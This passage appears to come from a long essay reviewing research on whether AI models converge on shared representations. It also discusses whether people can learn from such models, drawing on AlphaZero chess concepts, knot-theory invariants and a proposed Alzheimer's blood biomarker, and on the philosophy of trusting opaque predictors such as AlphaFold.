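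Nearly all the models did badly on large molecules unlike the materials most of them had trained on. Yet they were more alike on these molecules than on familiar materials, by two broader measures of similarity. They now grouped by design instead of training data. Their representations also lacked much of the same chemical information, so models can be alike because they share a weakness.

MACE-OFF, a model trained on small organic molecules, also predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was rather different from those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a narrow solution, and it did worse than the best of the other models on a more varied set of molecules. But a chemist who tested only small molecules would have found two good models with different representations, as the Rashomon effect predicts.

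### How much agreement comes from the measure?

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, near and far. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, so there are more chance matches. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, one from each model, which for a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model is the best of 768 pairs.

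To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole search. They counted only the part of each score above roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them or on the global structure.

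In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. In the animal example, A links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–trout and trout–salmon, and B links dog–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–trout and trout–salmon, so they share two links out of four. This score generally rose with model size, even after the correction. But both local and global agreement weakened as the researchers required distances to match more closely.

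Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have the same neighbours in two models because there are few other cars. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed. When there are more cars, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in a vision model and a car of the same make in a language model.

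This is a much stricter test, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of the small collection but less than 0.0001% of the large one. When the researchers always used the nearest 1%, agreement held steady. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Captions often omit details such as pose, which could explain some of the disagreement, but richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement. Fine distinctions matter in chemistry, where adding one methyl group can stop a molecule from binding.

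### Shared data and shared designs

Besides describing the same world, language models train on much of the same text, and nearly all are transformers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and shared data.

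I don't think these two scores are conclusive. Two untrained networks can look alike because both preserve much of the same text, and trained networks could be less alike overall but still share something they learned. But the paper also found that similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and was highest on hard problems that the models got wrong. Models with similar representations may therefore still use different strategies.

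In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer a broader version of this explanation. A species' Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems become alike to the extent that they share inputs, goals and limitations. If there is one best representation, the differences between good systems should be mostly noise, whereas the Umwelt hypothesis predicts systematic differences. The materials models fit the Umwelt prediction better, since they differed according to their training data.

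There is also evidence for convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) finds support for it in models that predict how an environment will change, although the models' designs limit how far they converge. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites proofs that representations converge at the optimum of several training objectives, under certain assumptions about how the data were generated. In practice, training may stop short of the optimum, and the data may not meet those assumptions.

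### More accurate, but less like us

Models could converge completely without becoming like people. To conclude that convergence makes them more like us, we also have to assume that brains share the representation the models are approaching, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes explicit. Huh and colleagues offer some support for this assumption by showing that language models trained on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, though this may be because people wrote the text. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a related hypothesis, that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match human brain activity. It also notes that models could converge on representations that people can't interpret.

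Vision researchers have compared networks with people and monkeys for more than a decade. At first, networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues reported that as networks became more accurate, the parts of an image they relied on became less similar to the parts people rely on. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that more accurate networks were also becoming worse at predicting the activity of monkey neurons.

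Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) bring this evidence together in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. On a public benchmark, networks predicted neural activity better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, rose to about 70%. At that point, the best networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less. In a separate test of hundreds of networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted neural activity no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

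To compare networks with people, the researchers asked participants to highlight the parts of an image that would help a student recognise the object. They correlated these maps with gradient-based maps from each network. The closest-matching network's maps explained about half the variation in the human maps, and agreement dropped sharply among more accurate networks. Some of these more accurate networks relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

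Gradients are an imperfect guide to what a network uses. The best-matching network was trained on images altered to fool it, which tends to make gradient maps cleaner, so part of the later drop could come from noisier maps. The neural results do not depend on gradients, but they come from monkeys.

By contrast, Linsley and colleagues cite several studies in which more accurate networks agreed more with people's decisions, including their mistakes. These results may be compatible with the maps, because a network could confuse the same two animals as people do while relying on different parts of the image. When Linsley and colleagues rewarded networks for matching the human maps, the networks made more human-like decisions and better predicted the activity of monkey neurons.

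Whether models become more like one another is therefore a separate question from whether they come to use human concepts. A network trained on human maps can become more like people without becoming more like other networks. On BrainBench, language models agreed more with one another than with neuroscientists about which items were hard. If ten accurate protein models all had a feature that matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, the feature would be less likely to be a quirk of one model. But it could still come from their shared training data, and biologists would have to work out what it meant.

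## Can people learn a strategy that a machine found first?

Experts might be able to learn a feature of an accurate model even if none of them can name it. Researchers have tested this most carefully in chess. Chess is not a science, but it suits this test because computers have long played it better than any person, centuries of recorded games show what people already knew, and researchers can use a few puzzles to check whether a player has learned something.

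### What AlphaZero shares with chess players

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead along many sequences of moves before the program chooses a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had never seen a human game. The probes could detect many concepts, such as whether a player is in check, how freely the pieces can move and whether the opponent threatens checkmate. For many concepts, probes did much worse on a network with random parameters. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the numbers of pieces alone, the weights settled close to the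 values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

The probes cannot show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves. The researchers also searched for patterns without specifying concepts in advance, but could not explain most of those they found in the later layers.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of this unfamiliar knowledge and teach it to people. They write $H$ for human knowledge and $M$ for machine knowledge. The overlap, $M \cap H$, includes knowledge of a queen's value. They looked for knowledge in $M - H$, which only the machine has.

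Because probes find only concepts that people can already label, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. They took positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other. For each position, AlphaZero's search gave a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. The researchers then looked for a vector $v$ that solves

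$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \geq v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ contains the network's internal numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ contains those for a rejected line. The conditions require the preferred line to have at least as much of the concept at every step. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$ makes most entries zero, which keeps the concept simple. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

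For example, suppose that a representation has three numbers, and that they are (3, 1, 4) for the preferred line and (1, 2, 4) for the rejected one. If the preferred line has to score at least 1 point higher, the smallest solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$, so the concept depends only on the first number. (Without a minimum difference, a vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so a working version needs some such requirement.)

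A real layer has up to 16,384 numbers, and one position supplies far fewer conditions than that, so many vectors will meet them. The simplest one may describe only that position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove vectors that describe only one position and vectors for concepts that people already have.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions, trained it to imitate the final version on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts the researchers illustrate, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the earlier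 version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of representations varied. They then calculated how well the first $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct $v$:

$$\text{novelty}_k = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

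A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept concepts with positive scores for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

The novelty filter is fairly lenient, because any positive difference counts. It is also based on what people play, not what they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new. In the teaching tests, students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions, even when both groups were tested on random positions, so the prototypes may be good lessons in chess generally as well as in the concept.

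### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

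| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but nearly half the total gain came from the first, who had started at zero. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

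Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. If that standard error is meant to measure variation between concepts, it is too small. Scores are whole numbers, and they rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With an average gain of 0.85, those results must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still probably be more than chance, but by a much smaller margin.

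The lack of a control group is a larger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, which would help with any puzzle chosen because AlphaZero's play is unusual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They could have tested this by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then giving them the same final puzzles. They made a similar comparison for the student networks. They describe the result as a proof of concept, given how few players of this strength are available.

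Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good play. McGrath and colleagues trained the program four times and examined its reply to a common opening, where experts consider two moves equally good. Two networks gave one of these moves a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. These were preferences before any search, but they show that AlphaZero can strongly favour one of two good moves. A grandmaster who chose the other would lose a point in this kind of test without playing worse. But in at least one published example, AlphaZero's plan was the only one that kept White's advantage.

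In another example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking Black to push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so a few moves later White could safely sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

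People can follow this plan once they have been shown it. Explaining what it has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept is much harder, and Schut and colleagues admit that the connection is not immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. If that was real learning, people can learn part of a machine's strategy from examples before anyone can state it. But until someone can state it, nobody can tell exactly what the grandmaster learned or whether AlphaZero uses the same strategy.

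### A new quantity in knot theory

In knot theory, mathematicians had more success in stating what they learned from a network. A knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra, such as a whole number called the signature, and others come from the geometry of the space around the knot, such as that space's volume. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that the two kinds were connected in some unknown way (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

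Researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a long list of geometric invariants. It did better than chance, which meant that the signature was related to the invariants. They then used gradients to score how sensitive the prediction was to each invariant, and retrained the network ten times to see how much the scores varied. Three invariants stood out, the real number $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of the complex number $\mu$. They describe a tube-shaped surface surrounding the knot. $\mu$ gives the length and direction of the meridian, a loop around the tube, and $\lambda$ gives the length of the longitude, a loop along it.

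A gradient can mislead, so the researchers trained a second network on these three numbers alone. It was almost as accurate as the first. The mathematicians then worked out how to combine the numbers into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda / \mu).$$

Here Re means the real part. For instance, if $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 0.5 + i$, then $\lambda/\mu = 4 - 8i$ and the slope is 4. Geometrically, someone who leaves the meridian at a right angle and walks straight ahead will eventually meet it again, having travelled one longitude minus $s$ times the meridian, where $s$ is the slope.

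The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature, $\sigma$, so the knot in the example should have a signature of about 2. Davies and colleagues first conjectured that the gap between the two could grow only in proportion to the knot's volume, plus a constant:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2.$$

Several large sets of knots, sampled in different ways, supported this conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form. They then returned to the attribution scores and took one of the next most important invariants, the injectivity radius. Roughly, this measures how large a ball fits at the tightest place in the space around the knot before it runs into itself. With this they proved that for some constant $c$ and every hyperbolic knot (the broad class for which these geometric invariants are defined),

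$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \leq c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Halving the radius makes the permitted gap eight times as large, which allows for the counterexamples. For most knots the radius is not very small, so the slope usually predicts the signature well.

Testing the network on more knots of the same kinds would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the first conjecture fitted those knots. The proof also means that the attribution scores didn't have to be reliable, since the mathematicians used them only to decide where to look. The mathematicians learned a fact about knots from the network, but the proof doesn't show that the network calculated the slope internally, so they may not have learned its strategy.

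Davies and colleagues used the same approach on a 40-year-old problem about symmetry. The question was whether certain polynomials can be calculated from large graphs without knowing what the graphs' links represent. A network predicted the polynomials from the graphs fairly accurately. Attribution showed that links of one type were unusually common in the parts of the graphs that most affected the predictions, although the network's input did not include the types. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting every graph into two simpler pieces, and they proved that the polynomial can be calculated from those pieces.

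That theorem did not settle the original problem, because choosing the split required knowing the types of link. They also conjectured that any split of the same general form works, which would settle the problem if true. They checked this conjecture on about three million cases but had not proved it. Given the braid example, those checks are encouraging but not conclusive.

### A proposed blood test for Alzheimer's disease

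In medicine, no proof can settle whether a pattern is real. Researchers recently tried to learn from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente built to analyse DNA fragments in the blood. These fragments come from dying cells and carry chemical marks, called methylation, that reflect which genes were active. The model's developers reported in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) that it detected Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy.

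Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports that a model for diagnosing Alzheimer's relied more on the lengths of DNA fragments than on methylation, which researchers had expected to be the main signal. Linear probes could read both methylation and length from the model's last layer. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to score each feature's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the total contribution, and all were closely related to fragment length.

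A fragment's length plausibly reflects how the DNA was packed in the cell it came from. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and when the cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the exposed stretches between them. A typical fragment is therefore about 167 letters long, enough for one spool and a short link. Unusually short fragments may come from cells whose DNA was packed abnormally. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

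The team next tried to do without Pleiades. They calculated seven simple measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept 11 that were consistently useful in repeated samples of the training data and combined them in a weighted sum. They tested the result on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
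|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire presents length as generalising better than the other two, but the intervals overlap too much for the test to show this. If about half the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by about 0.08. The training data also came from only 81 people, all in a single Oxford study.

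Goodfire also acknowledges that the length of the DNA fragments could reflect how laboratories collected the samples. Blood cells can burst while a sample waits for processing, which releases longer pieces of DNA. A signal that transfers to a second study is less likely to be an artefact of the first, though both studies could have the same artefact. The classifier did no better than chance (0.51) on data from Parkinson's patients, so it was probably not detecting brain disease in general. But a classifier that had learned some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also be expected to fail on the Parkinson's data.

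The evidence about Pleiades itself is also incomplete. Gradients do not show that altering the fragment lengths would change its diagnosis, and the simple classifier could work even if Pleiades used something other than fragment lengths. Goodfire also contradicts itself on a supporting detail, saying in one passage that the curve fragment lengths trace in the model's representation bends least at 167 letters and in another that it bends most there.

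Prima Mente is one of Goodfire's customers, so both companies benefit if the claim is true. They say they are testing it on larger groups. For now, I would treat fragment length as a good hypothesis rather than a biomarker.

### From checking models to learning from them

Biologists rarely use explanations of a model to learn new biology. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) reviews explanations of models that can design proteins and distinguishes five roles they could play: Evaluator, Multitasker, Engineer, Coach and Teacher. Only the Evaluator role is widely adopted. In that role, an explanation helps researchers check a model against what they already know, for instance by comparing the amino acids it relies on with those that biologists consider important. In the Teacher role, biologists would use an explanation to learn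 something from the model that they did not already know.

Checking a model is easier than learning from it. If an explanation of a model points to something unexpected, a biologist may have found new biology, but the model could be using a shortcut, or the explanation could misrepresent the model. Hunklinger and Ferruz point out that researchers have no record of a model's true decision process to compare an explanation with, and that different explanation methods can disagree. To tell these possibilities apart, the biologist needs evidence beyond the explanation itself.

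In the knot theory case, that evidence was a proof. Researchers found the same five retinal differences between men and women when they measured new photographs. Fragment length has passed one small test on new patients. In all three cases, the researchers could also state the idea briefly enough for someone else to test it without the network, for example by calculating the slope of a knot or measuring the length of a DNA fragment.

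Nobody has stated the chess concepts briefly, and the puzzles and their answers both came from AlphaZero, so there was no independent check. A different engine could at least test whether the grandmasters' new moves were better than their old ones. Machine-written proofs that Lean accepts have been checked independently, but many lack a short idea that mathematicians can learn and use.

Short, testable ideas may also be easier to find when people already have most of the terms needed to state them. The knot network received invariants that mathematicians had already defined, and the mathematicians formed the new ratio themselves. Fragment length was familiar from cancer research. In both cases the network pointed to an unexpected connection between known quantities, whereas the chess study looked for concepts that had no name.

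## What does success without a readable strategy imply for science?

Most biologists who use AlphaFold learn nothing from it about why proteins fold. They look up a structure in a public database of more than 200 million predictions and use it in their own work. In drug discovery, for example, researchers use a protein's predicted shape to design molecules that might bind to the protein. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (Zakharova, 2024) reports that they test the molecules in the laboratory but do not normally test the shape.

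A predictor could count as scientifically competent because its answers are usually right. A stricter standard would also require it to reach them in a way that still works when conditions change. Contests such as CASP have measured AlphaFold's accuracy on natural proteins with many known relatives, so a biologist studying an enzyme of this kind can use the results to judge the enzyme's predicted structure. The results are a poor guide to whether AlphaFold can predict the enzyme's shape after a dozen residues in its core are replaced with badly chosen ones. AlphaFold often predicts the original fold for altered proteins that probably would not fold at all.

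### Science beyond human abilities

In works from 2004 and 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that science no longer has to be limited to what human minds can do. He called a process epistemically opaque if a person cannot know everything that bears on whether its results are justified. He wanted philosophers to give up "anthropocentric epistemology", the assumption that human abilities set the standard for scientific knowledge.

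Scientists already rely on instruments they don't understand. A doctor can read a brain scan without knowing the physics of the scanner. According to Humphreys, this is possible because someone who knew the relevant theory built it into the instrument. Zakharova objects that this explanation doesn't cover AlphaFold, because its designers had no general theory of protein folding to build in.

The designers of the protein-folding model knew how to build a network that would learn the right kind of pattern. Residues far apart in the chain often touch in the folded protein, so the designers chose attention, which has no built-in preference for nearby positions. They also made the final stage respect the fact that rotating a molecule does not change its shape. Kieval and Westerblad, in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, call this kind of knowledge pragmatic understanding and argue that it gives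 scientists a principled reason to rely on a model they cannot explain.

This know-how supports using AlphaFold's prediction for the natural enzyme but gives a reason to doubt its prediction for the altered one. AlphaFold is designed to rely on a protein's evolutionary relatives, which may be a poor guide to amino acid replacements that have never been subject to natural selection. A biologist can work this out without knowing what any of the network's parameters do.

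Scientists also depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Inkeri Koskinen argues that this normally works because someone trustworthy understands each part, whereas nobody understands everything a deep network learns in training. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample and argues that depending on opaque AI raises no new problem of this kind. Published test results can replace some of the trust scientists place in one another, but a good colleague also declines questions outside her field. AlphaFold's confidence scores only partly replace that judgment, since they can stay above the usual threshold even for badly altered proteins.

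### Suggesting an idea and justifying it

Scientists can use a prediction to suggest a hypothesis that they test by other means, or they can treat the prediction itself as a finding. Since the 1930s, philosophers have called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity is a problem only in the context of justification, where scientists have to evaluate the reasons for a claim. For example, opacity was harmless in the case of the theorem about knots and their slopes, because the proof doesn't depend on the network that led mathematicians to the theorem.

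Duede's other example is a network that Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks would occur in the year after a large earthquake. It had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best available theory. The researchers then compared the network's map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities. Three measures of how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists can test a theory based on those measures against real earthquakes without knowing whether the network represents those measures.

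The same reasoning applies to both enzymes if the biologists use AlphaFold only to choose their next experiment. If the prediction for the altered enzyme is wrong, they will waste some time and then find out. Duede takes a stricter view of predictions that scientists treat as findings, and names protein folding as a case where opacity is a problem. A good record on test data supports such a prediction, but Duede thinks this support usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require.

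That seems too strict for the natural enzyme. Doctors accepted many drugs because trials showed they worked, long before anyone knew how. Duede's caution is justified for the altered enzyme, but mainly because nobody has measured AlphaFold's accuracy on such proteins. If biologists knew AlphaFold's strategy, they might be able to predict whether it would work on these proteins. Since they don't, they need new measurements.

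Experiments can expose a model's bad suggestions, but they cannot make up for hypotheses it never suggests. In 2024, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned that AI tools can give scientists illusions of understanding. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because they can predict it. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. They may also treat the tools as objective, although the tools reflect their makers' choices. If a whole field adopts the same tools, it could produce more results while understanding less.

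Messeri and Crockett based this warning largely on research on how people overestimate their understanding, rather than on measurements of scientists who use AI. Some failures of interpretability methods are consistent with the warning, such as saliency maps that looked sensible even for randomised networks. In the enzyme example, the biologist could come to believe she knows why the protein folds, and her colleague could then trust the second prediction because of that belief.

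### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Many philosophers believe that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue in *Does the no-miracles argument apply to AI?* that if this reasoning works for theories, it also works for AI systems such as AlphaFold, provided they have a long record of successful new predictions.

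Rowbottom and colleagues first have to explain how a network could be right about anything, since it contains no sentences that could be true or false. They replace truth with accuracy, which a network can have just as a map can. Some philosophers object that only a person with intentions can use one thing to represent another. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that on leading theories of the mind, brain states represent things without anyone intending them to, and a network's states could do so too.

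The argument also needs some care with probability. Let $S$ mean that a system predicts successfully and $A$ that it represents its subject accurately. By Bayes's theorem,

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S)}.$$

Even if accurate systems usually succeed and inaccurate ones rarely do, a successful system may still be inaccurate if accurate ones are rare enough. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore follow an earlier proposal to estimate $P(A)$ from the share of all systems in the field that succeed:

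$$P(A) = \frac{P(S) - P(S \mid \neg A)}{P(S \mid A) - P(S \mid \neg A)}.$$

In one example, accurate theories succeed 90% of the time, inaccurate theories succeed 10% of the time, and 30% of all theories succeed. The proportion of theories that are accurate, $P(A)$, is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is accurate is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3, or 0.75.

This result depends heavily on how often inaccurate systems succeed. If they succeeded 25% of the time instead of 10%, $P(A)$ would fall to about 0.08 and the final probability to 0.23. The higher figure is plausible for neural networks when success means a good score on data like the training data. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, for example, did very well on such data. Inaccurate systems should succeed less often at new hospitals or on new kinds of molecule, so success on varied tests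 is better evidence than a high score on one.

Rowbottom and colleagues argue that AlphaFold's success needs more explanation than its training provides. Training explains how AlphaFold became accurate, but not what in the trained network makes its predictions accurate. Similarly, they say, Wimbledon's qualifying rules explain why the finalists as a group are good, but not what makes a particular finalist good.

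That reply seems right, but AlphaFold may succeed because it accurately represents the shapes of natural protein families, not the forces that fold them. Rowbottom and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always obvious what a network has learned to represent. This makes little difference for the natural enzyme, but the argument would help with the altered one only if AlphaFold represented the forces, and its record on natural proteins does not establish that.

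A successful prediction can depend partly on a false assumption. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. To estimate the planet's distance from the Sun, he used the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets that turned out not to hold in general. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore apply the argument to everything that goes into a prediction as a whole, rather than to each part. They claim only that the argument is as good for AI as for theories, not that it is sound, so someone who finds its conclusion absurd for AI could reject it for both.

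### Understanding the model and understanding the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that a model's opacity is not the main obstacle to using it to understand the world. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he ran with two types of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other type.

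Schelling's model demonstrates only one way that segregation could arise. To explain a real city, researchers also need evidence that people move for the reasons the model assumes. Years later they found some, though not much. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Nobody had to know whether Schelling had used coins or a computer, or which programming language a later version used, to learn from the model. Sullivan concludes that a neural network can also help people understand a phenomenon if there is enough evidence connecting the two.

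Schelling's rule was explicit, so researchers knew what to look for in real cities. But deciding which link to test is harder when nobody knows what a network relies on. Researchers may not need every detail of the network, but they need at least a rough account of its strategy before they can check whether the world works the same way.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. A network trained on measurements has an empirical connection to its subject because it finds real dependencies in the data, but the causal mechanism behind those dependencies remains unknown. Jensen compares such networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without its cause. Kepler's ellipses are an example. This description fits the case of the natural enzyme well. AlphaFold reliably connects sequence and shape, but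 the biologist doesn't learn what makes the chain fold.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, place a similar distinction at the centre of their criticism of predictive AI. From the Sun's angle, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from its height, or its height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. They define a mechanism as a pair,

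$$m = (\mathcal{V}, f),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains some things and their properties, and $f$ describes how they change. A good explanation uses as few mechanisms as possible to account for as many observations as possible, and scientists can reuse the same mechanisms elsewhere. Networks trained only to predict have no particular reason to organise what they learn in this way.

Posner and colleagues also don't expect researchers to extract mechanisms from a network after training. They say interpretability is about the model, not the world. Their evidence includes the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's forces and single-cell models that track which genes vary together rather than which regulate others.

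An explanation of a network describes only the network until somebody tests it against the world, but it can be a useful first step, as it was for the mathematicians who studied knots. The orbit experiments are also less decisive than they seem, because a later network represented forces much better when researchers changed its inputs and shortened its context. This partly supports Posner and colleagues' alternative of designing networks to favour simple, reusable mechanisms from the start. A mechanism for attraction between charges, for example, might still apply to the altered enzyme. So far the alternative is only a proposal, and they leave open whether larger predictive models would develop such mechanisms anyway.

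Some forms of understanding do not require an explanation. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe three, each due to a different philosopher:

- Daniel Wilkenfeld measures understanding by how much correct information someone can generate from a small amount of stored information.
- Henk de Regt requires scientists to be able to predict roughly what will happen without an exact calculation.
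- Finnur Dellsén requires a model of what depends on what.

AlphaFold does well by Wilkenfeld's standard, since one trained network can generate hundreds of millions of structures. De Regt's standard is about what people can do, and AlphaFold doesn't let a biologist guess a fold by looking at a sequence. By Dellsén's standard, AlphaFold has captured how shape varies among natural proteins much better than how it depends on individual residues. So whether AlphaFold understands proteins depends on the standard, but only Dellsén's directly concerns what would happen to the altered enzyme.

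### Are AlphaFold's predictions scientific knowledge?

Zakharova presents the problem as three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way to find it out.

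If AlphaFold's unconfirmed predictions count as knowledge, they must follow from some principle of protein folding that also counts as knowledge. But if AlphaFold contains such a principle, nobody can read it.

In support of the second claim, Zakharova points out that astronomers know when Halley's comet will return because they know the laws behind the prediction. By contrast, a good record of guessing which discoveries will win a Nobel Prize does not give someone scientific knowledge of those discoveries. Even a high success rate does not seem to be enough for knowledge, since a person with a lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing without knowing that the ticket will lose.

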